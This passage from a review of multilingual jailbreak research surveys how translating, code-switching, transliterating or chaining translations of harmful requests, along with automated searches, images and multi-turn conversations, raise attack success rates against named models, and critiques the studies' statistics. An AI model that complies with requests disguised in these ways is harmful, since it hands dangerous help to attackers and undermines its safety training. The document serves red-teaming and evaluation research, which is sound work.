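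He also warns against ranking the models. When he calculated the bypass rate from the same answers using three versions of the English-safety condition, all meant to estimate the same quantity, nine of the ten models changed rank.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Model X answers 90 requests safely in English and fails on 36 of them in translation, a bypass rate of 40%. Model Y answers only the 60 most blatant requests safely in English and fails on 18 of them in translation, a rate of 30%, so Y looks better. But X may have failed on only 15 of those same 60 requests, or 25%, which would make X look better on the requests both models handled safely in English. X's overall rate is higher because it also includes the 30 harder requests that only X handled safely in English.

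Picking the worst language from such a study can also overstate its weakness, because the highest score may be partly due to luck. If the true success rate were 30% in all 78 languages and successes in different languages were independent, the highest measured rate would be about 37% with 266 requests per language. Averages over whole language families are much less affected.

Migone's rates are far above the averages of 0.4% to 13% that Neuwinger and colleagues measured in 60 languages. The two studies used different models, translations and judges, and Migone's rates leave out requests that failed in English. Welo Data also describes its prompts as a mixture of harmful, controversial and safe ones, and models probably answer controversial questions more readily than requests for help with a crime. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most without a test that changes one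 at a time.

### Four ways to change the same request

The studies so far mostly varied the language and left the rest of the message alone. *Minionese*, the July 2026 benchmark by Ifebi and colleagues, also varies how the language appears in the message. For each of its 385 harmful requests, GPT-5.4 wrote a harmless twin with the same structure. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence has a twin asking for a letter that encourages peace. People checked that the sentence structure and length matched. The team then changed every request and its twin in four ways for each of 18 languages, for a total of 55,440 prompts.

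Standard translation puts the whole request into the other language, as in the earlier studies.

For code-switching, the team compared each request with its harmless counterpart and found the stretch of words that differed. They translated only those words and left the rest in English.

Transliteration first translates the request and then changes the script. For most languages, the team wrote the translation in Latin letters. Romance languages such as French and Spanish already use Latin letters, so the team wrote those partly in Cyrillic.

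In the last transformation, which Ifebi and colleagues call translationese, software translates the English request into, say, Korean, then back into English, and then into Korean again. The final Korean text has drifted in wording and reads more like machine output than a standard translation does.

The team ran the prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under standard translation, the success rate was generally higher in languages with less training text. Llama's average was about 8% in the best-resourced tier and over 70% in the two lowest. It complied with all the requests in Yoruba, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 97% in Zulu. In the lowest tier, the average was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya. Swahili is one tier higher, but its success rate was 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya.

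The other transformations changed the picture considerably.

| Model and language | Standard translation | Transformation | Rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya, Korean | 14% | Translation chain | 51% |
| Aya, Korean | 14% | Transliteration | 98% |
| Llama, Hindi | 15% | Translation chain | 48% |
| Llama, Hindi | 15% | Transliteration | 99% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 100% | Code-switching | 82% |
| Llama, Zulu | 97% | Code-switching | 85% |
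| Qwen, Yoruba | 75% | Transliteration | 0% |

The translation chain was most effective in languages with a moderate amount of text. Ifebi and colleagues think the round trip produces wording in which the models recognize harm less easily. Another possibility is that some requests had lost their harmful meaning by the third translation. The models would answer these harmlessly, but the scoring would still count the answers as successful attacks because it counts anything short of a refusal.

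The effect of transliteration depended on the language's usual script. Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, which the models refused fairly well in their own scripts, reached attack success rates between 84% and 99% in Latin letters on at least one model. Rates for French, Scots Gaelic and Yoruba, which are already written in Latin letters, fell to nearly zero. This split appeared in all three models, and Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more than resources here. The finding matters in practice because many people type languages with other scripts in Latin letters. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey of research on mixed-language text, describe Hindi in Latin letters as typical of online writing. It has no standard spelling, which makes it harder for a model to process.

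Of the four attacks, code-switching had the most even success rates. They were moderate to high in every tier and rose much less steeply as language resources fell. In the lowest tier, Aya complied with 62% of the code-switched requests in both Yoruba and Zulu and 42% in Guarani. Standard translation did better against Llama in Yoruba and Zulu, as the table shows, although Ifebi and colleagues say that code-switching is the strongest attack in that tier. Code-switching is more useful to a tester who doesn't know which languages are weak, because it rarely fails completely.

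Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should change little beyond accents and tone marks, and it is not clear why this would cut Qwen's compliance from 75% of requests to none. The paper also puts Qwen's rate for transliterated Yoruba 38 points below its English rate, and for Russian 48 points below. If the Yoruba rate is zero, the English rate is 38% and the Russian rate would be negative. The direction of the script effect is probably right, since the effect is so large for Korean and Hindi, but the near-zero results need to be replicated.

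The choice of judge may matter even more. *A Translational Note* tested the same Llama model in Yoruba and counted between 5 and 8 unsafe answers out of 75, or at most 10.7%, while *Minionese* reports 100%. The two tests used different requests and translation software. They also judged answers differently: the *Note* used a small safety classifier to label each answer safe or unsafe, while *Minionese* checked only whether the model had refused. If the model misreads a Yoruba request and gives an irrelevant answer, the attack counts as a success in *Minionese* but not in the *Note*. The *Minionese* judge agreed completely with human readers on a random sample, but that can only confirm that it recognizes refusals. No Yoruba speaker checked the labels in the *Note*, so the lower figure is uncertain too.

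The sharp drop in refusal that Ifebi and colleagues report between their second and third tiers is also based on few cases. They classed each combination of language and transformation by whether the model mostly refused. The share of combinations that Llama mostly refused fell from 75% in the second tier to 31% in the third, and Qwen's share fell from 88% to 50%. Each of these tiers has four languages and therefore 16 combinations, so Llama went from mostly refusing 12 combinations to mostly refusing 5. Swahili accounts for four of the 16 combinations in the third tier.

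### Mixing languages in text and speech

Linguists sometimes reserve "code-switching" for switches between sentences and "code-mixing" for switches within one, though Gupta and colleagues note that many people use the terms interchangeably. In a mixed sentence, one language usually supplies the grammar and the other supplies some of the words. Bilingual speakers also follow rules about where they switch. For example, they tend to switch where the word order fits both languages. The mixtures in *Minionese* keep English grammar and swap in words without following these rules, so they resemble real bilingual messages only loosely.

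In *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*, Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) combined up to ten languages in a single message and tested ten models. They report 46.7% more successful attacks than with ordinary English requests, and more than earlier multilingual methods achieved. Their judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it carried out the attack, according to the instructions reprinted in *Code-Switching Curriculum Learning for Multilingual Transfer in LLMs* (2024). Their success rate therefore includes partial credit and is not directly comparable with a rate that counts each answer as a success or a failure.

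*Multilingual Blending* (2024) shows that mixing languages can make models comply with more harmful requests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o complied with under 3% of harmful requests in any single high-resource language, and GPT-4o complied with none in English. Mixing high-resource languages with each other raised the rates to 42% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for GPT-4o, and mixtures that included lower-resource languages reached 66% and 34%. The rate peaked at around four languages and fell when the researchers added more. Both models are now old, so the figures are best read as evidence that a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests in each language separately and still comply with many when the languages are mixed.

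*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine audio models with spoken harmful requests. The researchers translated 100 requests from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish, and made a mixed version for each of the ten possible pairs of the five languages. In the mixed versions, 40% to 60% of the words came from the second language. Native speakers checked the text and the synthetic speech.

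On average, the models complied with 16.4% of requests in a single language, 17.0% of those that mixed English with another language, and 20.9% of those that mixed two languages other than English. Compared with single-language requests, the non-English mixtures raised compliance from 6.8% to 16.8% in GPT-4o's audio version and from 2.7% to 7.9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but lowered it from 24.8% to 10.7% in SALMoNN, an open model. Mixing with English made little difference on average, and three of the nine models complied slightly less often with those mixtures than with single languages.

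The rise to 20.9% overstates the effect of mixing languages. The single-language average includes English, in which most of the models were safest, and the non-English mixtures do not, so part of the increase must come from removing English. A fairer comparison would compare the German-Italian mixture with German alone and Italian alone. Ceccatelli and colleagues list single non-English languages among the most vulnerable conditions.

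The control with harmless requests suggests that confusion alone does not explain why the models complied with more harmful requests when languages were mixed. The models answered 70.9% of harmless requests in a single language and 55.7% in non-English mixtures, so they did have more trouble with the mixtures. Confusion alone should have lowered their compliance with harmful requests as well.

### Why the dimensions need a joint search

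It would be cheaper to search the languages first and the transformations second. A tester could find the worst language under standard translation, then try every transformation on that language alone. This works if each language and each transformation adds a fixed amount to the success rate:

$$R(\ell, t) = \mu + \alpha_\ell + \beta_t$$

Here *μ* is a baseline, *α* is the contribution of language *ℓ*, and *β* is the contribution of transformation *t*. If the formula held, the worst language would be the same under every transformation, and the worst transformation would be the same in every language.

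The *Minionese* results show that testing languages in only one script can miss a weak point. Transliteration raised the attack success rate by 84 points for Hindi on Llama and lowered it by 75 points for Yoruba on Qwen, and the split by script recurred in all three models. A tester who screened Aya with standard translation would see a 14% success rate in Korean and choose Swahili, at 95%, without learning that Korean reaches 98% in Latin letters. A screen that kept every language with at least two successes in ten requests would still drop Korean about 58% of the time. A tester who tried only transliteration would wrongly conclude that Qwen was safe in Yoruba.

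Scoring errors could change the exact figures, but only a large error could turn a gap of 84 points into a constant effect. The high-resource mixtures in *Multilingual Blending* support the same conclusion, since the languages in them looked safe on their own. The weakest language therefore depends on the transformation, so a claim about a model's weakest language should also name the script and the form of the message.

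Testing every combination of language and transformation takes many more queries than testing them in sequence. With 385 requests per cell, the full *Minionese* grid of 18 languages and four transformations takes 27,720 harmful queries per model. Testing the languages first and then three more transformations on the worst one would take 8,085. Extending the grid to the 79 languages in Migone's study would raise the total to 121,660, and mixing every pair of those languages in just one way would add nearly 1.2 million.

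## Automated search and combination with other jailbreaks

An automated search uses the model's answers so far to choose what to try next, so it doesn't have to test every combination of language, script and jailbreak. Red-teaming researchers have mostly used quality-diversity, bandit and evolutionary search. These methods differ in what they keep from one attempt to the next, what they change and how they score the result. All three could also vary the language, but few published systems do.

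### Quality-diversity search

A search that rewards only the most harmful answer tends to find one attack that works and then produce variations on it. Quality-diversity search collects many different attacks and tries to make each as strong as possible. Samvelyan and colleagues built Rainbow Teaming on a 2015 algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites, which divides possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one found in each cell.

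Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten categories of harm and ten styles of attack, or 100 cells. In each round, the program picks a stored attack at random and chooses a different cell for the next version, favouring cells that hold weak attacks. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell, and the program discards the new version if it is too similar to the old one. Otherwise, the target model answers the new version. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the attack already in the cell, and the program keeps the attack that drew the more harmful answer. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum, and once an attack reaches it, a better attack cannot score higher.

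After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored attacks worked on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024. These figures are the share of cells in which about 20 tries produced a working attack, so they are not comparable with the success rate of translated requests that each get one try. The search did worse when the program wrote every attack from scratch or when it rewrote attacks only within their own cell, which suggests that an attack that works for one kind of harm is a good starting point for another.

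Any feature with a list of possible values can be an axis of the grid, so language could be one. A grid of 10 harm categories and 20 languages would have 200 cells, and 2,000 rounds would give each cell about ten tries. An attack that worked in Swahili could become the starting point for one in Zulu. With enough rounds, though, nearly every cell would hold a working attack, and all 20 languages would look equally weak. To find the weakest, the tester would have to compare how many tries each language took.

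*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed the grid so that each cell keeps every attack that scores above a threshold. The score is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is unsafe. The judge can score many attacks at once because it no longer compares them in pairs. On Ministral-8B, the method collected more than 10,000 distinct attacks, while Rainbow Teaming's grid holds 100. *RainbowPlus* kept the original two axes and did not add language. If language were an axis, the number of attacks in a cell might be a better measure of a language's weakness, because it keeps growing after the first success, provided that every language gets the same number of tries.

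A grid also requires someone to choose its axes in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (November 2026) drops the grid and sorts attacks into "species" by how similar their text is. Attacks in different scripts have little text in common, so a method like this would probably separate them without any instruction to consider language.

### Bandit search

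A bandit search starts with a fixed list of options, such as 70 known jailbreaks or 60 languages. It scores each request as a success or failure, tracks how often each option has succeeded, and changes only which option it uses for the next request.

Thompson sampling is a common way to choose. Suppose that the options are languages and that language *ℓ* has had *s* successes and *f* failures so far. The program draws a random number for each language from a distribution that reflects its record, and sends the next request in the language with the highest draw:

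$$\theta_\ell \sim \text{Beta}(1 + s_\ell,\ 1 + f_\ell), \qquad \text{next language} = \arg\max_\ell \theta_\ell$$

Suppose that after ten requests in each of two languages, three have succeeded in the first and none in the second. The draws average 0.33 for the first language and 0.08 for the second. The second language has the higher draw only 4.5% of the time, so it gets about one request in 22. If that request succeeds, the second language's share goes up.

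Shukla and colleagues applied several bandit algorithms to 70 jailbreaks and 15 open models. The algorithms learned from one set of requests which jailbreaks to prefer, and were then tested on 1,239 others. The benefit was largest on models with unusual weaknesses. On GPT-OSS-20B, Thompson sampling succeeded on 49% of the requests, while one of the jailbreaks that worked best across all 15 models succeeded on about 6%. A search over languages could help in the same way, since the language in which safety training is weakest also differs between models. The study's highest success rate, an average of 97% across the models, came from letting the attacker try five different jailbreaks per request, so it reflects retries as well as good choices.

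The team also found that preferences the algorithm learned on one model often worked on another. Those learned on Gemma 3 12B succeeded on 87% of requests to the larger Gemma 3 27B, two points below those learned on the larger model. Preferences learned on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on only 21% of requests to Grok, a commercial model. Where such transfer works, an attacker can do most of the searching on their own computer, where no company will notice the refused requests.

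Bandit search is good for finding a weak language quickly, but it ranks the others poorly. A language in which the model happens to refuse the first ten requests may get very few more, so its measured refusal rate stays rough. Shukla and colleagues tested mostly in English. They suggest adding translation-based jailbreaks to the list of options, but warn that the answers would be harder to judge.

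### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate attacks. In each round, it alters or combines the better ones, scores the results and drops the weakest. Rainbow Teaming is evolutionary too, but its grid stops the population from converging on a single type of attack.

In *REPRO*, published in October, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined evolutionary search with a bandit algorithm. A small open model running on a single consumer graphics card rewrote and merged the attacks, while Thompson sampling chose among 14 families of strategies from earlier jailbreak research. The search eventually succeeded on every request against all 36 models tested, including GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a subset of 211 tests on five models, the median number of queries was 24.

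Alotaibi and Ahmed qualify the 100% success rate themselves. The judge that guides the search also decides whether it succeeded, and the search stops as soon as the judge accepts an answer. The figure therefore means that, for every request, the search stayed within its budget and found an answer the judge accepted. Making dozens of tries per request also gives the judge more chances to accept an answer by mistake.

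### Which searches choose the language

*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists Rainbow Teaming under multilingual red-teaming, along with a Polish version of it and a system that automates conversations in several languages. Only the last compares languages, and it tests every language on its list instead of searching.

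Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa (2025) created the Polish version in *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language*. They borrowed the idea of harm categories and attack styles, but drew both at random and had a Polish model write a prompt for each draw. Nothing learned from one prompt affects the next, so the result is a large test set rather than a search. Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) built the conversation system, MM-ART, in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built CC-BOS in *Obscure but Effective*, which searches over strategies with the language fixed as classical Chinese.

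| Study | What it keeps | What it changes | What it scores | Role of language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Best attack in each cell | Harm category and attack style | Which of two answers is more harmful | Could be an axis |
| Dang and colleagues | All strong attacks in each cell | Harm category and attack style | Probability that an answer is unsafe | Could be an axis |
| Shukla and colleagues | Success record of each jailbreak | Which jailbreak to use | Success or failure | Could be an option |
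| Alotaibi and Ahmed | Population of attacks and record of each strategy | Wording and strategy | Judge's rating | Translation is one source of strategies |
| Huang and colleagues | Population of strategy combinations | Strategy | Judged compliance | Fixed: classical Chinese |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Nothing | Harm category and style, at random | No score guides it | Fixed: Polish |
| Singhania and colleagues | The conversation so far | The next message | Whether any answer was unsafe | Seven languages, all tested |

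REPRO comes closest to choosing the language itself. Some of its strategies come from the 2023 study by Yong and colleagues that translated requests into low-resource languages, so the bandit can favour translation where it works. But the 100% success rate combines all 14 families, so it does not show how much translation contributed or which language was weakest. None of the systems in the table divides its queries among a long list of languages according to results and reports the weakest.

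The Polish study found large differences between models. Llama and Mistral models gave unsafe answers to 20% to 32% of its 18,656 harmful prompts. Two models from the Bielik family, built for Polish, did so for 45% and 64%, so a model that specializes in a language is not necessarily safer in it. The four PLLuM models, which their developers had trained against Polish attacks, did so for about 1% or less but refused 5% to 9% of harmless prompts. The study had no matching English test, so it cannot show that any model was weaker in Polish than in English.

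### Conversations in seven languages

MM-ART tests whether a model that refuses at first will comply later in a conversation. Each conversation starts from an English message. Singhania and colleagues at Amazon used 117 messages written by people, 178 from MultiJail and 1,190 that two open models wrote from human examples.

Amazon Translate then translates the opening message into the test language, and the target model answers in that language. The software translates the answer back into English for the attacker model, Mixtral-8x7B, which writes the next message in English for the software to translate. After five turns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the English version of the answers. The team had the attacker write in English because its messages were worse in other languages.

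The tests covered six models, all from 2024, in English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with about 62,000 conversations in total. An attack counts as successful if any of the five answers in a conversation is unsafe.

| Model | English | Safest language | Weakest language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.8% | English, 58.8% | Japanese, 94.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.5% | English, 40.5% | Japanese, 84.9% |
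| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0% | English, 27.0% | Japanese, 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5% | French, 37.4% | Japanese, 62.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 40.2% | Spanish, 37.7% | Japanese, 58.2% |
| Command R+ | 37.6% | English, 37.6% | Hindi, 63.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest model in English, but in Japanese it was less safe than Mistral Large 2 and Command R+. Meta does not officially support Japanese on the Llama models, which may partly explain this, but the models still answer in Japanese. For Mistral Large 2, the success rates in Japanese, Arabic and Hindi were within 1.3 points of each other, so the test does not clearly show which language is worst. Averaged over the six models, the success rate was 41% in English, 49% in the three other languages with Latin alphabets and 65% in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The paper gives 68% for the last group, but that figure leaves out Arabic.

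The study's two best-known figures, 71% and 195%, are relative increases calculated without the two smallest Llama models. In English, the jailbreak success rate rose from 21% after one turn to 36% after five, an increase of 71%. The 195% figure compares Japanese after five turns (62%) with English after one (21%), so it combines the effects of language and conversation length. In conversations of the same length, the success rate was 62% higher in Japanese than in English after one turn (34% against 21%) and 72% higher after five (62% against 36%).

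The success rate could rise over five turns simply because each turn is another try, so the increase does not prove that long conversations weaken a model's refusals. A conversation that has produced an unsafe answer stays counted, so the rate can never fall. If each turn had an independent 21% chance of success, five turns would produce at least one unsafe answer 69% of the time, far more than the 36% observed. Turns are not independent, though, because some topics are much harder than others. Finding out whether the conversation itself helps the attacker would require a comparison with five fresh attempts on the same topics.

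A model that refuses early also seems less likely to give an unsafe answer later. The target refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, and only 6.6% of those later produced an unsafe answer, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. Singhania and colleagues suggest that the refusal stays in the text the model reads and makes later refusals more likely. The openings that models refuse are probably also the most blatant ones, which would also lower the rate of unsafe answers.

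The choice of judge affected the absolute rates more than anything else. When the team replaced Claude with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, success rates were four to five times lower, although languages with other alphabets were still rated less safe. The team read some of the conversations and concluded that Llama Guard was missing many unsafe answers. Machine translation mattered less. On the MultiJail openings, human and machine translations gave first-turn success rates within five points of each other. The largest gap was in Bengali, where machine translation weakened the attack.

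### Classical Chinese and a search over strategies

CC-BOS, which Huang and colleagues published in February 2026, tests how far a search can get within a single language, classical Chinese, the formal written language of ancient China. A large literature in classical Chinese survives, so it is not a low-resource language in the usual sense, but models probably see very little of it during refusal training. That makes it a good example of mismatched generalization.

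The search describes each attack by eight choices of strategy, and a language model writes the request in classical Chinese to match them. The search starts with five combinations and runs for at most five rounds. In each round, it changes some choices at random and copies others from the best combination so far, with larger random changes when progress stops. Under the published algorithm, it can score up to 55 attacks per request.

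To score an attack, the program translates the target's answer into English, and GPT-4o rates how fully the answer complies on a scale from 0 to 5. If *ρ* is that rating, the score is

$$F = 20\rho + 20 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer contains no refusal phrase}]$$

The maximum score is 120, and an attack counts as successful at 80 or more. An answer with a rating of 3 and no refusal phrase therefore counts as a success.

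On 50 requests from AdvBench, the search succeeded every time on all six target models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and were all released in 2025 or earlier. The average harmfulness rating of the answers was between 4.7 and 4.9 on five of the models but only 3.14 on Claude. A success requires a rating of at least 3, so if the ratings were whole numbers, at least 43 of Claude's 50 answers were rated exactly 3. Claude's answers rarely exceeded this threshold, even though the search continued until it found a perfect score or ran out of rounds.

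The team then built up the attack on Claude one part at a time.

| Attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Classical Chinese alone | 18% |
| Classical Chinese with strategies | 60% |
| Classical Chinese with strategies and search | 100% |

This ablation, which adds or removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, measures how much strategies and search add to an attack already in classical Chinese, but it can't isolate the effect of the language because every row uses classical Chinese. The 18% may include requests that Claude would have answered in plain English, though probably few, since two earlier searches, PAIR and TAP, succeeded on 2% and 0% of the requests. The 18% is also based on only nine successes, so its 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 31%.

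The final increase from 60% to 100% may come more from retries than from clever searching. If a single combination of strategies works 60% of the time and tries are independent, at least one of five tries will succeed 99% of the time. On GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues also tried combinations at random, which succeeded on 90% of the requests and used an average of 6.10 queries per success, compared with 1.28 for their search. But their search also starts with five combinations chosen at random. If the 1.28 counts individual attacks, most runs must have ended before the search could use any earlier results, and it is unclear why random search would need so many more queries.

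In an appendix, Huang and colleagues make the comparison missing from the ablation, though on a different model. They ran the same attack on GPT-4o in three languages.

| Language of the attack on GPT-4o | Success rate |
|---|---|
| English | 82% |
| Modern Chinese | 86% |
| Classical Chinese | 100% |

Strategies and search alone were therefore enough for 82% of the requests in English. Classical Chinese added 18 points over English and 14 over modern Chinese, or nine and seven requests out of 50. Those gaps are probably more than luck, but the four points between English and modern Chinese could easily be chance. All three versions had the same settings, so extra tries cannot explain the advantage of classical Chinese.

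Two things could still distort the comparison with English. The team designed the strategies around classical Chinese, so the English version may be weaker than an attack designed for English, which would exaggerate the effect of the language. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so classical Chinese could make a larger difference on a model that resisted the English version more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be such a model, but without an English or modern Chinese run on Claude, we can't tell how much of the 100% comes from the language. AutoDAN-Turbo-R, an earlier automated attack that did not rely on classical Chinese, succeeded on 74% of the same requests to Claude, which suggests that the language is not essential for most of them.

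The same search that worked in classical Chinese also succeeded on 94% to 100% of the requests in Latin and Sanskrit, across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. These rates are too close to the maximum to show in which language the models are weakest. To find out, a tester would need to weaken the attack, for instance by removing the strategies or allowing only one try.

Filtering both requests and answers with Llama Guard 3 stopped more than half of the otherwise successful attacks.

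| Target model | No filter | Filter on requests and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 100% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 22% |

Translating the answers into English before filtering lowered the classical Chinese attack's success rate further, from 28% to 20% on DeepSeek-Reasoner and from 22% to 20% on Gemini. Filters can thus catch much of what refusal training misses, but they may have language gaps of their own. On Gemini, the success rate of the best earlier attack fell from 92% without filters to 0% with them, while the classical Chinese attack still succeeded on about a fifth of the requests.

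### Whether combined effects add up

If a language and another jailbreak each add a fixed amount to the success rate, as in the additive formula for languages and transformations, their combined success rate can be calculated from the rates measured with neither, with the language alone, and with the other jailbreak alone.

$$R_{\text{predicted}} = R_{\text{language}} + R_{\text{other}} - R_{\text{neither}}$$

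If the rate with both changes is higher than this, each makes the other more effective. If it is lower, each makes the other less effective, or the rate is already close to 100%.

In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) test this cleanly. They translated 420 harmful requests from English into Czech, German, Spanish, French, Slovenian and Valencian, then sent each one as ordinary text and as an image of the same text in black letters on a white background. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2-VL, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table compares some of their results with those of MM-ART and with the 2023 test in which Deng and colleagues added an English role-play jailbreak to translated requests.

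| Target model | Language | Other change | Neither | Language alone | Other change alone | Predicted sum | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2023) | Average of nine | Role-play prompt | 1% | 10% | 72% | 82% | 81% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Average of nine | Role-play prompt | 1% | 6% | 28% | 33% | 41% |
| Four models in MM-ART | Japanese | Five turns | 21% | 34% | 36% | 49% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Slovenian | Image | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 21% |
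| Qwen2-VL | Slovenian | Image | 2% | 9% | 3% | 10% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Slovenian | Image | 11% | 5% | 4% | −2% | 22% |

On ChatGPT, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, but in the other rows it was larger. Singhania and colleagues write that the gains from translation and from longer conversations add together, but in their data the combined gain is larger than the sum. Among conversations that were still safe after the first turn, 19% became unsafe in the next four turns in English and 42% in Japanese. The Japanese rate was more than twice the English rate in these later turns, compared with 1.6 times in the first turn.

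Whether effects "add up" depends partly on the scale. Going from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the second adds 40 times as many points. If two changes each raise the success rate by some multiple, their combined effect will exceed the sum of their separate effects. For GPT-4.1 mini in Slovenian, multiplying would predict 10%, still well below the 21% observed. But the inputs are rounded to whole numbers, and a baseline of 0.6% instead of 1% would raise the prediction to about 17%. The data therefore rule out simple addition for this model but do not clearly rule out multiplication.

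Putting the request in an image made Llama 4 Scout safer in English, where the rate fell from 11% to 4%, and less safe in Slovenian, where it rose from 5% to 22%. Because the effect changes direction, it depends on the language whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio.

As with transliteration, testing one change at a time can miss a weak language. When the requests were sent as text, GPT-4.1 mini complied with at most 2% of them in every language, so a search over languages alone would have found nothing worth pursuing. When they were sent as images, it complied with 5% in English, 10% in Spanish, 19% in German and 32% in Valencian, so testing the image attack only in English would also have given little warning.

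The figures may be off for individual languages. Derner and Batistič used machine translation and checked only a sample, and all seven languages use the Latin alphabet. Misreading the images is unlikely to explain the whole effect. When the Slovenian requests became images, GPT-4.1 mini's refusal rate fell by 25 percentage points and its rate of harmful answers rose by 19. If the model had failed to read the text, most of the lost refusals should have become confused or irrelevant answers.

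Adding a second jailbreak does not always make an attack more successful. When Derner and Batistič added a well-known jailbreak prompt to the images, the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 mini fell in six of the seven languages and stayed the same in Slovenian. They suggest the extra prompt may have triggered the model's defences.

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, argues from a September pilot that a strong jailbreak can become weaker in other languages. He tested two Gemini 2.5 models on 30 general harmful requests and 30 about financial crime, using an attack that disguises each request as a routine data task and requires the answer to be in English, Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Undisguised English requests succeeded at most 7% of the time, while disguised ones with English answers succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. The rate was lower with answers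 in another language in 11 of 12 comparisons, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash on financial crime it fell from 100% in English to 33% in Arabic.

Addagada concludes that the jailbreak had already overcome the refusal, so the other language could only make the answer worse. This is plausible, since his judge required answers to be specific and useful. But the attack stayed in English and only the language of the answer changed, so the test provides little evidence about translated requests. It also lacks a condition with a plain request and a non-English answer, which is needed for the sum above. On the financial requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in English 78% to 89% of the time when asked for Spanish or Arabic. The fall to 33% is therefore mostly due to how the model reacted to the language instruction, and cannot be due to its poor Arabic.

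The statistics are also weaker than they look. Addagada reports a probability of about 0.003 that 11 of 12 results would be lower by chance. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but each group of three uses the same English result. If that result was unusually good by chance, all three comparisons would shift in the same direction. The drop on financial crime for Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large for this to matter, but most of the other drops are small enough that it could.

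Measuring an interaction takes more requests than measuring a single success rate, because it combines the errors of four rates. With 30 requests in each of the four conditions and rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about 36 points. With 420 requests per condition, as in the image study, it is about 10 points, and somewhat less if the same requests tend to succeed in every condition. An automated search could therefore pick a promising combination, and the tester could then run the four conditions on 420 new requests for only that combination, which would take 1,680 queries.

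## Tests by native speakers, governments and companies

Most of the searches described so far are fully automated. A tester can therefore send thousands of queries, but will find only the failures that the judge model detects. Native speakers can tell whether a translated request still means what the tester intended, whether people would phrase it that way, whether the act is illegal where they live, and whether the answer would help anyone.

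The broadest record of what speakers notice comes from a joint test led by Singapore's government-run AI Safety Institute, with public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. People who knew each language then read the answers and checked the judge model's verdicts.

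### What native speakers notice

One English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word meaning "copy", and the answer changed with it. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs a good deal from the informal language people might use with a chatbot.

Testing a particular variety of a language can be hard, as it was with Cantonese. The translation software kept switching to Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct the prompts heavily. The models seemed to understand the corrected prompts but rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One model replied in English to half of the prompts and in Mandarin to another 42%, so a "Cantonese" score for it is mostly based on answers in other languages.

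Whether an answer is harmful can depend on local law. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the request was harmless in Canada because the copyright expired there in 2016. Conversely, an answer that is low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on biological materials, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). This brief on tests for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and hacking risks comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

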